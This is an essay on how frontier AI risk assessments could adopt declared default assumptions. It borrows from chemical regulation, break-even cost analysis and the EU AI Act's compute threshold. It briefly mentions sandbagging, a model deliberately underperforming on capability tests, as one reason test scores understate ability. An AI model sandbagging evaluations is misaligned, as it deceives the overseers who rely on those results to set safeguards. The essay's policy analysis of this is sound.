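# Default inference rules for frontier AI risk assessment

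## What a default inference rule is and where AI assessment needs one

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability of their time. Before a developer releases one, its own staff and sometimes outside testers assess whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, or could do serious harm acting on its own. They have to reach a verdict even though they will have no evidence on some relevant questions, perhaps because nobody ran the right test or because the result was unclear. They then have to assume an answer, whether or not they write the assumption down. For example, a team that finds no dangerous capability and clears the model for release has assumed that the model has none.

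A default inference rule, or default for short, is an assumption that assessors declare in advance, apply wherever evidence is missing, and keep until someone presents evidence against it. The vocabulary comes from US regulators of toxic chemicals, who have used defaults for decades.

### The idea in chemical regulation

The main source is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), usually called the Red Book. Congress wanted to know whether federal agencies would judge cancer risks better if assessors worked apart from regulators, and if everyone followed uniform guidelines. The Red Book concluded that the basic problem was incomplete data, which reorganising the agencies would not fix.

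The committee's opening chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, shows how incomplete data makes an assessment uncertain. Toxicologists usually test a chemical on rats or mice at high doses, since low doses would produce too few tumours to detect, but regulators need to know the risk at much lower doses. To estimate this, an assessor fits a curve to the animal results and extends it downward, and several curves fit about equally well. For one cancer-causing nitrosamine, three such models fitted to the same data put the dose that would give cancer to one rat in a million at 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion, a ninetyfold range. A bigger experiment would hardly settle which curve is right. The largest on record used 24,000 animals and was designed only to find the dose that raises tumour incidence by 1%, while agencies often worry about risks between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000.

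The committee called the plausible choices at such a point "inference options". It counted 25 such points in deciding whether a substance causes cancer, and 13 more in determining how the risk varies with dose. An assessor who chooses freely at each one mixes science with a judgement about how cautious to be, and may lean towards the answer the agency already wants. As a remedy, the committee proposed the inference guideline, which it defined in *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment* as "an explicit statement of a predetermined choice" among the options. The agency chooses once, and its assessors apply that choice to a series of chemicals. To keep the guidelines from becoming rigid, the committee proposed in its *Recommendations* that assessors use a designated "default option" unless specific scientific evidence suggests otherwise.

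This rested on a distinction between risk assessment, which estimates how large a risk is, and risk management, which decides what to do about it given costs, law and politics. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two apart in their thinking, but it conceded that assessment can never be free of policy, because choosing the more cautious curve is itself a policy choice. A default keeps that choice in the assessment, but has agencies make it in writing before a particular case comes up.

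In 1986, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) addressed the low-dose problem by telling its assessors to assume that risk at low doses falls in proportion to dose, unless they had adequate evidence for another model. The National Academies' *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment* later explained the reasoning. The proportional model had substantial support in data and theory, it was more cautious than most plausible alternatives, and the agency had a policy of being cautious when it did not know which model was right. The default put the burden of persuasion on whoever wanted a different model, without claiming that the proportional model was known to be correct. Many defaults settle much smaller questions. For example, AIHA's *Technical Guidance Summarizes Default Values in EPA Risk Assessments* (2025), a notice from the industrial hygienists' association, mentions values that the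 EPA may use when it does not know what type of container will carry a new chemical.

### Where the evidence runs out in an AI assessment

Assessors of AI capabilities also have to choose what to assume. An assessment starts with a threat model, a written account of who could use the model to cause what harm and by which steps. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sketches a simple one in which a moderately resourced criminal group attacks small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, using AI to harvest e-mail addresses, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages. Assessors can study how such groups have worked so far, but they cannot look up how much skill, money, time and access to the model the next group will have. They have to make assumptions about these, and the rest of the assessment depends on them. They also cannot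 be sure that their list of threats is complete. The paper describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

Testers cannot let a model attack a real firm, so they next design a proxy task, a safe substitute for the dangerous one, such as breaking into a mock network. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that testers learn much less from a failure on the proxy than from a success. Failure shows that the model can't do the real task only if any model that could do the real task could also do the proxy. A model with another route to the same harm could fail the test and still be dangerous. Real tasks also tend to have fuzzy goals and surroundings that react to what the model does, and tests reproduce both poorly.

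The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to show its best performance through prompts, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The resulting score is a lower bound on what the model can do, and a determined user might get more out of it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, testers may give a model less computation, fewer attempts and weaker tools than it will have in use, and small changes in a prompt can shift the results. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

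Assessors compare their evidence with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. This comparison is uncertain, partly because a test score measures ability and there is little guidance on how to infer risk from ability. The threshold may also be poorly justified. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a safety case and lists the objections that remain open. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. One objection is that a comparison with human-level skill may understate the risk, because an AI may use strategies that have no human counterpart, though the paper adds that no alternative threshold is available. Another is that no derivation supports the case's headline target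 of 1 in 10,000.

The decision to release, restrict or hold back the model belongs to risk management, but it raises one more factual question, which is how far today's results apply to the model's successor. Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual plan for models that do not exist yet. Developers test for precursor capabilities, skills that should appear before the dangerous ones do, and if a model shows them, they stop until they have sufficient precautions in place. The plan works only if the interval between the precursor and the dangerous capability is wide enough for a test to fall inside it, and nobody has a method for predicting how wide it is.

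Assessors who don't mention these points still decide them implicitly. Barnett and Thiergart identify the usual assumption that if evaluators cannot get a model to perform well on the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy. In *Science and Decisions*, a 2009 review of EPA practice, a National Academy of Sciences committee criticized similar "missing" defaults in chemical assessment, which were habits that no guideline contained. Assessments often left out chemicals that nobody had studied enough, so those chemicals carried no weight in the decision. This had the same effect as ruling them harmless, though no official had ever made such a ruling.

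### Declare and justify

In November 2024, Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that regulators require developers to state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. They list three assumptions for existing models and seven for future ones, and assess how far a developer could justify each one. Their assessments depend largely on whether the concern is misuse by people or harm by a model acting autonomously.

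| Model | Assumption | Can a developer justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existing | Assessors have considered all relevant threats | Perhaps for misuse; much harder for autonomous models, which may notice routes that humans miss |
| Existing | A model that fails the proxy task would fail the dangerous task | Potentially for misuse, given expert knowledge; unclear how for autonomous models |
| Existing | Elicitation was adequate | Perhaps for misuse; unclear how for autonomous models |
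| Future | The threat list covers the next generation of models | Not at present for misuse; not feasible for autonomous models |
| Future | Proxy tasks measure the precursor capabilities | As for existing models |
| Future | Dangerous capabilities cannot arrive without the precursors | Not rigorously, at present |
| Future | Elicitation of the precursors was adequate | As for existing models |
| Future | The gap in computation between precursor and danger is large enough to catch the precursor in time | No |
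| Future | Assessors track everything that raises capability | Perhaps, if developers have to report honestly |
| Future | Forecasts of capability are accurate | Not yet, for want of a track record |

The verdict on elicitation depends on whether the threat is human misuse or a model acting on its own. Evaluators can give themselves an advantage over human misusers by fine-tuning a version of the model that has had no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. If evaluators cannot elicit a capability under those conditions, outsiders probably cannot either. When the threat is the model itself, there is no human opponent to outdo. Evaluators have to get close to the true limit of what the model can do, and they cannot tell how close they are. Barnett and Thiergart also note that precursor and dangerous capabilities might share an underlying factor and appear together, with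 no gap between them. They doubt that forecasters will have time to build a track record, because few generations of models may remain before dangerous ones arrive. They reached all of these verdicts by argument and ran no experiments, so measurement could still change some of them.

Under their proposal, developers would publish the list with its justifications, leaving out anything that would alert malicious actors to new threats, and third-party experts would review it. Development and certain deployments should not continue if the list is missing or the reviewers find the justifications inadequate. Existing practice seems to fall short of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on how clearly they state the assumptions behind their assurance processes, and gives one provider 10%. It recommends that the provider state, for example, how common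 it assumes sandbagging to be.

A default inference rule fills the same gaps with an assumption that is set before anyone sees a result and is the same for every developer. A developer that wants to use a different assumption has to argue against the default. Under declare and justify, each developer writes its own list of assumptions, possibly after it knows how its model performed. Two developers can then fill the same gap with different assumptions, each supported by a respectable argument, and outsiders cannot compare their verdicts.

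The two approaches also differ on what to do when nobody can justify an assumption. Barnett and Thiergart would have development stop. They judge that at least four of the seven assumptions about future models fail today, so applying their rule strictly would immediately halt a great deal of work. A default lets assessors proceed, for instance by adding a stated amount to the measured capability before comparing it with the threshold. Barnett and Thiergart could fairly reply that an amount chosen without evidence is no substitute for evidence, and that they are trying to prevent a false sense of security. I think that reply would succeed against a lenient default.

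This argument is weaker against a strict default. If a model is counted as over the threshold until someone shows otherwise, the two proposals are nearly equivalent.

### Four candidate rules

Four of the gaps in the assessment come up so regularly that a standing rule for each is worth considering.

| Rule | Conservative version | Permissive version |
|---|---|---|
| Under-elicitation rule: a model can do more than tests showed, by a stated margin, unless testers show that their elicitation was adequate | A wide margin, and a demanding test of adequacy | A narrow margin, which falls away once testers have made a reasonable effort |
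| Continuity rule: capability changes predictably between models that differ by less than a stated step, so results for one can stand for the next | A small step, and new tests after any change in training method | A large step, with new tests only after signs of a jump |
| Adversary rule: a would-be misuser has a fixed level of skill, money, time and model access | A skilled, well-funded team with months to spend and a copy of the model | A novice with a small budget and the public product |
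| Untested-capability rule: a capability that nobody has measured, or that tests could not settle, counts as present or as absent | Present until evidence rules it out | Absent until someone demonstrates it |

The step in the continuity rule would probably be an amount of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data.

A default that is usually conservative can be permissive in some cases, and the reverse. Applying an older model's results to a newer one is permissive when the older model tested as safe, and conservative when it tested as dangerous. A skilled adversary can get more out of a model than a novice can, but may also need it less. Assuming an expert user could therefore make the model look safer if the threshold concerns uplift, meaning how much the model's help raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with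 the tools they would otherwise use. The National Academies committee encountered the same problem in animal studies, where pooling every tumour type could raise or lower the apparent hazard, depending on how the cases were distributed. Whoever writes a default therefore has to check whether it is conservative or permissive in the cases it will cover.

### The parts of a usable default

The under-elicitation rule in the table is too incomplete to apply. It needs a trigger, the condition under which it applies, such as testers having had no chance to fine-tune the model. Its content must include the size of the margin and the unit of measurement. Its scope must name the models and kinds of harm it covers, and Barnett and Thiergart's split between misuse and autonomy suggests that the two need different margins. The rule also needs an author with the standing to set it, though who that should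 be is a separate question. It needs a review date because AI is changing even faster than toxicology, where the National Academies committee wanted guidelines reviewed periodically to keep up with fast-moving science.

The remaining part is the rebuttal standard, the kind and strength of evidence needed to set the default aside in a particular case. Chemical regulators have had the most trouble with this part. A decade after the Red Book, National Academies reviewers found that the EPA had never clearly said what it would take to depart from a default. In practice, the agency seemed to wait for a consensus among knowledgeable scientists. The reviewers could not agree on a better wording. In 2009, *Science and Decisions* was still calling for clear criteria, and it attributed much of the delay in some assessments to long arguments over whether data were good enough to replace a default.

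In at least one case, the EPA did specify what would rebut a default. By default, the agency treats a chemical that causes cancer in animals as a cancer hazard for humans. Unleaded petrol and several chemicals caused kidney tumours in male rats but not in female rats or other species. Researchers traced the tumours to a protein that male rats make in large amounts and that has not been detected in humans. In 1991 the agency set out criteria and required a chemical to meet all of them before assessors could disregard such tumours. Some scientists still thought that another mechanism, which could put humans at risk, was at least as plausible. Even so, everyone could see what the agency had accepted as a rebuttal and for which class of chemicals.

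A default can also fail by being too hard to depart from. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration wrote its cancer guidelines as binding regulations, in language that allowed little deviation. Writing them took three years and produced a record of more than 250,000 pages. The National Academies committee found in 1983 that the agency had not based any published assessment on them.

Wilson (1998) argued in *Default and Inference Options* that how firm a default should be depends on the decision it serves. Where one agency makes many similar decisions, usually with two possible outcomes, Wilson favoured firm defaults that policymakers set, that deliberately lean in one direction and that only strong evidence can override. For ordinary scientific estimates, he preferred a best guess that analysts revise as they learn about the case. Threshold decisions about frontier models resemble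 the first kind, since assessors repeatedly face the same yes-or-no question. But there are far fewer of them than decisions about chemicals, and no single agency makes them, so the argument for firm defaults applies only in part.

No regulator, standards body or developer appears to have adopted a set of default inference rules for frontier AI under that name, but parts of such a set exist in separate documents. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin, a deliberate gap between the measured level and the level treated as unacceptable, and company policies contain other parts. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave the margin out and that they apply their capability thresholds in different ways. They also point out that in aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather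 than individual companies.

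## Theory: when a cautious presumption is worth its cost

An assessor who must presume that a model has or lacks an unmeasured capability can be wrong in two ways. The developer may pay for safeguards against a capability the model lacks, or release the model without safeguards against one it has. The losses from these two errors usually differ greatly, and the choice of default depends on the ratio of those losses.

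### The break-even probability

Suppose safeguards cost C whether or not the model has the capability. If it does, releasing it without safeguards leads to an average loss of L, which the safeguards would prevent. L already accounts for the chance that nobody misuses the model. For example, if an attack would do damage of 10,000 and there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody carries one out, L is 1,000.

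Let p be the probability that the model has the capability. Adopting the safeguards costs C whether or not the model has it, and going without them carries an expected loss of pL. Safeguards are therefore the better choice when pL is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L. Meteorologists use the same ratio to calculate how likely bad weather must be before a precaution is worth taking.

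Safeguards can be worth their cost even when the model probably lacks the capability they guard against. Suppose they cost C = $20 million and would prevent a loss of L = $1,000 million if the model has the capability. The break-even probability is then 2%. An assessor who is 95% sure that the model lacks the capability should still recommend safeguards, because the expected loss without them is $50 million. Needless safeguards waste at most $20 million, while omitting necessary ones costs a net $980 million.

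A real safeguard prevents only a fraction e of the loss, so it saves epL on average, and the break-even probability rises to C/(eL), which is 4% when e = 0.5. A safeguard that prevents less than 2% of the loss is not worth 20 even when the capability is certain to be there.

If L is also uncertain, someone who wants the lowest average cost should use the average value of L, which can be far from a typical one. If L is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000, the average is 5,050 and the break-even point falls to about 0.4%.

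| Assumptions | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| C = 20, L = 1,000, safeguards fully effective | 2% |
| Safeguards prevent half the loss | 4% |
| Safeguards prevent a tenth of the loss | 20% |
| L is 100 | 20% |
| L is 10,000 | 0.2% |
| L is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000 | About 0.4% |
| Safeguards also forfeit benefits worth 80 | 10% |

The formula is useful even to an assessor who cannot estimate p. In *The Limits of Quantification*, Sunstein (2014), who headed the White House office for reviewing federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, recommends break-even analysis to regulators who cannot put a number on a benefit. One of his examples is a US rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. On most reasonable assumptions, its measurable costs exceeded its measurable benefits by at least $200 million. The Department of Transportation went ahead because of benefits it had not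 priced, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child. A regulator using break-even analysis would judge whether those benefits could plausibly be worth enough to cover the gap.

Regulators can sometimes judge whether a rule is worth its cost by finding upper or lower bounds, or by looking at comparable cases. When they can do neither, Sunstein says they should identify the missing information and state the conditions under which the rule would be worth its cost. An AI assessor could likewise write, for example, that safeguards are worth their cost if the probability that the model has the capability exceeds 2%.

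### When a default changes the decision

A default matters only if assessors would otherwise reach a different decision, or could not agree on one. Suppose the break-even point is 2%. If the evidence puts p between 5% and 40%, safeguards are worthwhile throughout that range, and assessors don't need a default to choose them. If the range is 0.01% to 0.5%, safeguards are not worthwhile, and presuming the capability present would only waste money. The default determines the decision when the range includes the break-even point, as 0.1% to 10% does, because assessors could then defend either answer.

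A default can also fail to change what a developer does for practical reasons. The developer may already have the same safeguards in place against another threat. Or it may have published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so it can no longer control what people do with their copies.

### Best estimates and cautious bounds

The person writing a default can set it at the most likely value or at a cautious bound. For example, the under-elicitation rule might apply to a model that scores 50 on a test where the capability threshold is 70. Suppose that in past cases better elicitation added a median of 10 points, and more than 25 points one time in fifty. A best-estimate default adds 10 points, which leaves the model below the threshold at 60. A cautious bound adds 25 points, which puts it above the threshold at 75.

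If the break-even probability is 2%, the cautious bound gives the right answer here. Better elicitation adds more than 25 points in 2% of cases, so the chance that it adds the 20 needed to reach the threshold is at least that high. In general, an assessor can get the same result as the formula by finding the value in the distribution of plausible scores that the true score has only a C/L chance of exceeding, and comparing it with the threshold. When C/L is 2%, that value is the 98th percentile. If L were only 40, the median would be the right value to use, because needless safeguards would waste 20 and omitting necessary ones would lose a net 20. A best-estimate default therefore suits cases in which the two errors do about equal harm.

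Experiments can answer the scientific part of this choice, which is how many points better elicitation adds and how often. Choosing the 98th percentile over the 90th is a policy decision, because it depends on how much weight to give each kind of loss and on who bears it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford meeting of experts, recommends safety buffers that reflect both parts. It would scale the buffer to the measurement error in each field and require larger buffers for more dangerous systems, with a higher burden of proof for anyone who wants to shrink them. It argues that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk is acceptable, though at present companies mostly do.

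Assessors can easily make a bound too cautious. An assessor who deliberately inflates p and then compares it with 2% has counted the harm of a miss twice, since the 2% already reflects it. Combining several cautious defaults has a similar effect. Suppose the total error is the sum of four independent errors of equal size, each following a bell curve, and assessors set the allowance for each at its 98th percentile. The chance that the total error exceeds the combined allowance is then about 1 in 50,000, so the assessors are acting on far smaller risks than the 1 in 50 they chose. Errors in a real assessment will not combine this simply, but anyone who applies several cautious rules together should check the result as a whole.

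### Making the developer produce the evidence

A default can also affect how much evidence there will be. This argument comes from contract law, where courts fill gaps in contracts with default terms. In 1989, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that instead of always choosing the term most parties would have wanted, courts should sometimes choose one that a party dislikes, to give that party a reason to reveal what it knows. They called such a term a "penalty default".

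Their classic example is an 1854 English case in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. That rule gives a miller with a lot at stake a reason to say so before the journey, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

Developers usually know more about their models than any regulator does, and they can run tests that outsiders cannot. Suppose a developer must pay 20 for safeguards unless it shows that its model lacks some capability, and it thinks a good test has a 90% chance of showing that. It should be willing to pay up to 18 for the test. Under the opposite default, the developer needs safeguards only if somebody demonstrates the capability. The same test then has a 10% chance of costing the developer 20 and no chance of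 saving it anything, so a developer that considered only its own costs would not run the test.

The argument is weaker when a developer cannot yet produce the evidence. The miller only has to write a sentence, but a developer may need months of research, and for some capabilities there is no convincing test. The penalty then falls on harmless and dangerous models alike and does not help tell them apart.

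The presumption could still encourage developers to invent a test. A developer that expects to release ten harmless models would save 200 by proving them harmless, which might cover the cost of the research. But once the method is public, its competitors benefit too, so each developer has a reason to let someone else pay. Developers might also find it cheaper to lobby for a weak rebuttal standard, or to produce studies that look rigorous but settle little.

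Given Barnett and Thiergart's conclusions about elicitation, the argument is stronger for human misuse than for harm by the model itself. A rule for untested capabilities should therefore separate those that could be tested but haven't been from those that nobody knows how to test. For the second group, a strict presumption has to be justified mainly by the losses it would prevent.

### The case against cautious defaults

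*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) makes the best-known argument against precaution in general. Sunstein criticizes the strong form of the principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and demands regulation even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely. He objects that it gives no guidance, rather than that it is too strict. Regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so the principle would forbid every option if applied consistently. Sunstein thinks it seems to work only because people overlook some of the risks. For instance, they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind.

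An AI developer that withholds a model because it might help attackers also withholds it from people who would have used it to find and fix software flaws. A default that counts only the effect on attackers is the kind of rule Sunstein criticises.

The break-even approach avoids this problem as long as C includes the safeguards' full cost to society, including lost benefits. Sunstein accepts that spending money to prevent a small chance of disaster can be sensible. However, his criticism applies to a rule that presumes an untested capability is present and triggers restrictions regardless of their cost.

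Lost benefits are hard to include in practice. Caputo and colleagues agree that they matter, but note that medical advances are hard to credit to a particular model in advance, and that it is unclear how to weigh economic growth against deaths from a terrorist attack. They conclude that risk tiers should focus on harm until measurement improves. This is itself a default that counts unmeasured benefits as zero, so it understates what is lost when safeguards are imposed.

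In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probability estimates of AI risk are not well founded. A well-founded probability, they say, needs either a record of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI risk has neither, so forecasters give personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

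There are at least two replies to the objection about probabilities. Sunstein's *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* answers a similar objection about bank regulation, arguing that wide ranges are no reason to stop comparing costs and benefits, since some of the estimates may be implausible or self-serving. The other reply is that a permissive default also depends on a probability. If the break-even point is 2%, anyone who treats an untested capability as absent is acting as if p were below 2%, and has no better basis for that figure.

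Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. When astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, the uncertainty was in their measurements, and further observation resolved it. The risk of nuclear war is different, because more observation will not reveal how events will unfold. Uncertainty about whether a model has a particular capability is mostly of the first kind. This favours temporary defaults that apply while testers collect more evidence, provided that useful evidence is obtainable.

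The objection about freedom seems strongest when the default triggers a licence requirement or a ban, and is weaker when the default leads a company to monitor its own service more closely.

The blogger oliviahelens replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the two authors are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but that the important question is how transformative AI might be. This distinction between likely and possible outcomes also matters for defaults, because an assessor can have a good forecast of the most likely outcome and still not know whether the chance of a much worse one is above 2%.

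Another objection is that caution achieves little when others are less careful. Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that adversaries can match the best models within months, so restrictions delay them only briefly and cut the public off from useful tools. To include this in the formula, suppose that attacks would be spread evenly over a year, and that after three months attackers could get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. Safeguards would then prevent only a quarter of the loss, and the break-even point would rise from 2% to 8%. It would rise further if customers moved to the rival in the meantime.

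Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest around the most capable systems, which also pose the most risk. A default that binds every developer in a market would ease that pressure, though it would not bind rivals abroad.

Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience over restrictions, through measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grids find their security flaws. These measures help wherever the attack comes from, and they make cautious defaults less necessary because they reduce L. If they cut L from 1,000 to 200, the break-even point would rise to 10%. But Kapoor and Narayanan say governments have so far done little of this, and assessors have to use today's value of L. The two approaches can also work together, since a few months' delay is more useful if defenders use the time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing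 models before release could help in this way.

### Irreversible harm

Defenders of precaution often reply that some harms cannot be undone. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, points out that any loss is irreversible in the sense that time moves only forward, and distinguishes two more useful meanings. One concerns option value, the benefit of keeping choices open until more is known. The other concerns the loss of something unique that nothing can replace.

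Option value can justify waiting even when permanent safeguards are not worth their cost. Suppose the probability p that a model needs safeguards is 1%, below the break-even point of 2%, and a test will settle the question in three months. If the developer publishes the weights today, it cannot recall them, and the expected loss is 10. Waiting for the test is better because its expected cost is only 4.2, which is 4 for the delay plus a 1% chance of needing safeguards that cost 20.

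The answer changes if the developer keeps the weights and offers the model through its own servers, because it can then release the model now and add safeguards if the test finds the capability. The expected cost is 2.7, from a 1% chance of losing 250 to early misuse and then paying 20 for safeguards. Option value therefore supports more caution about publishing weights than about offering a service that the developer can change or withdraw. If no informative test is coming, option value doesn't support caution in either case.

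The argument from unique losses is an argument for a higher L. A pandemic that kills millions is worse than any sum of money it destroys, and an assessor may reasonably set L to reflect that. But if L is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any precaution, however burdensome. The same reasoning would also justify refusing the safeguards if anyone could imagine a way for them to contribute to a catastrophe, which leads back to the paralysis Sunstein described. Anyone who argues from irreversible harm therefore has to give a finite L, or a probability below which the risk no longer counts. Caution can also cause irreversible losses, for example when patients die waiting for a treatment that a withheld model would have helped develop.

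### Risk models and the ALARP test

Assessors could also replace fixed presumptions with a quantitative model of the risk. The nuclear industry moved toward such models after 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study estimating the probabilities of reactor accidents. Critics attacked the estimates, and the commission partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults accounted for much of the danger, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such faults that same year.

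A similar model of AI-enabled cyberattacks multiplies the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. For instance, 50 attackers who each make four attempts a year, with a 1% success rate and damage of 5 million dollars per success, cause an average of 10 million dollars in damage a year. If AI doubles the success rate, the average rises to 20 million. Experts give a range for each input, and the model combines them into a range for the total. Analysts can then see which inputs matter most and revise each one separately as evidence arrives, whereas a fixed default usually stays in force until someone rebuts it.

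The weakness of this method is that errors also multiply. If each of the four inputs could be too low by a factor of three, the total could be too low by a factor of 81. Caputo and colleagues therefore recommend quantitative estimates only where the error is tolerable. They consider cybersecurity a good candidate because incident reports provide a baseline and small harms will probably appear before large ones. For risks that are hard to measure, they would use a set of representative scenarios or, if that isn't possible, capability thresholds.

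A risk model still needs defaults, because someone has to enter a figure for unknowns such as the attackers' skill. Analysts can also combine a model with break-even analysis. In 2007, RAND used a probabilistic model of terrorism losses to examine what a US border rule would have to achieve to justify its cost.

British safety regulation requires whoever is responsible for a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This is stricter than breaking even. If a regulator took "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than five times the benefit, a developer would have to adopt our safeguards, which cost 20, whenever they saved at least 4 on average. That lowers the break-even probability from 2% to 0.4%. Because the multiplier makes the caution explicit, assessors can use their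 best estimate of p.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recommend bringing ALARP into safety cases for frontier AI. They acknowledge that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite, and suggest that ALARP eases this problem by letting the responsible party deploy once reducing the risk further would cost too much. That works only if the severity is finite, since no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. In the safety-critical industries they describe, established standards also help determine what counts as enough. They note that frontier AI lacks such standards, so a developer has a great deal of room to decide that it has done enough. ALARP also doesn't specify what value of p to use when nobody has measured the capability, so a developer that adopts it will still need a default.

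## Defaults already written into laws and company policies

Several default assumptions are already in force. The European Union's AI Act contains one that applies to any company putting a large enough model on the EU market. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* adds others for companies that sign it. Developers also have voluntary policies, which they can change at any time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in its third major version, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second.

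| Text | Trigger | What assessors presume | What displaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Training took more than 10²⁵ operations | The model is among the most capable | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments from the developer |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 2 | The model scores no higher than an accepted one, and no known difference adds risk | It is about as safe as the accepted model | Reasonable grounds to think the risk is materially higher |
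| Code of Practice, Appendix 3.2 | Customers run similar models with certain tools | They will run this one with those tools too | The developer can exclude such use |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | The developer cannot find a qualified outside evaluator | The assessment may be less certain | Nothing stated |
| Anthropic, as advice to the industry | An AI system could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely | The risk needs an answer | A "strong argument" that the system will not do so |
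| OpenAI, threshold decisions | Automated test scores stay below preset levels | The model may count as lacking the capability | Other evidence, such as expert testing |
| OpenAI, derived models | The parent model was below the "High" threshold | The derived model is below it too | Reason to believe capability rose significantly |

### A presumption based on training computation

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". They have to evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A model counts as one of these if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to establish early on, so Article 51 lets regulators presume it for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations).

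Article 52 lets a developer dispute the presumption, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the procedure. The developer estimates the computation before its main training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, sometimes before training has begun. It can attach arguments that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them for an unfinished model, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's size, architecture and training data.

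The Commission then decides whether the arguments are well enough supported and "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The developer must provide the evidence, and its extra duties continue during the review. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The rebuttal standard is vaguer than the procedure. In the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission is to reject poorly substantiated arguments when the developer "was not able to demonstrate" that the model poses no systemic risk. This is harder than casting obvious doubt on a presumption, and a developer could cast that doubt without showing that the risk is absent. The Guidelines also don't specify how far below the leading models a model has to score. The EPA's criteria for kidney tumours in male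 rats were much more specific.

The European Commission was clearer about the simpler question of which models count as general-purpose. A model normally does if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Exceptions are possible in both directions, and the Guidelines give examples, such as a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that doesn't count because it can only transcribe speech. The section on disputing systemic risk has no such examples.

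A developer disputing high-impact capabilities has to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, not that it is harmless. The Commission says the level that counts as "most advanced" will change over time. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026, and it performs about as well as the best models of 2024. The company has a reasonable case for leaving the class, even if the model could do as much damage as those models could in 2024. Removing it may still be sensible if defenders have caught up or attackers can already download something better, but the Commission's test includes neither condition.

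The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason for a developer to leave the class, because the underlying risks remain and someone has to keep assessing them. This separates a model's capabilities from its developer's efforts to manage them, much as the Red Book committee wanted.

The presumption leads to testing, reporting and security work, all of which cost less than withholding a model. The break-even probability is therefore low, so a rough trigger such as training computation may be good enough. The developer has a reason to produce evidence, since it can't escape the duties otherwise. However, a company that already complies for its other models may find it cheaper to comply again than to contest the presumption.

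No presumption applies to models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can still designate such a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but someone first has to notice that the model belongs in the class. A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

*Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act institutionalises uncertainty instead of resolving it, by making systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category. This objection is weak against the computation threshold, since any default leaves the underlying question open. It is stronger against the rebuttal standard, because a developer can't tell in advance how much evidence will be enough.

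Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. The list won't show how often developers rebut the presumption, because it omits models whose developers succeed.

### Allowing for what tests miss

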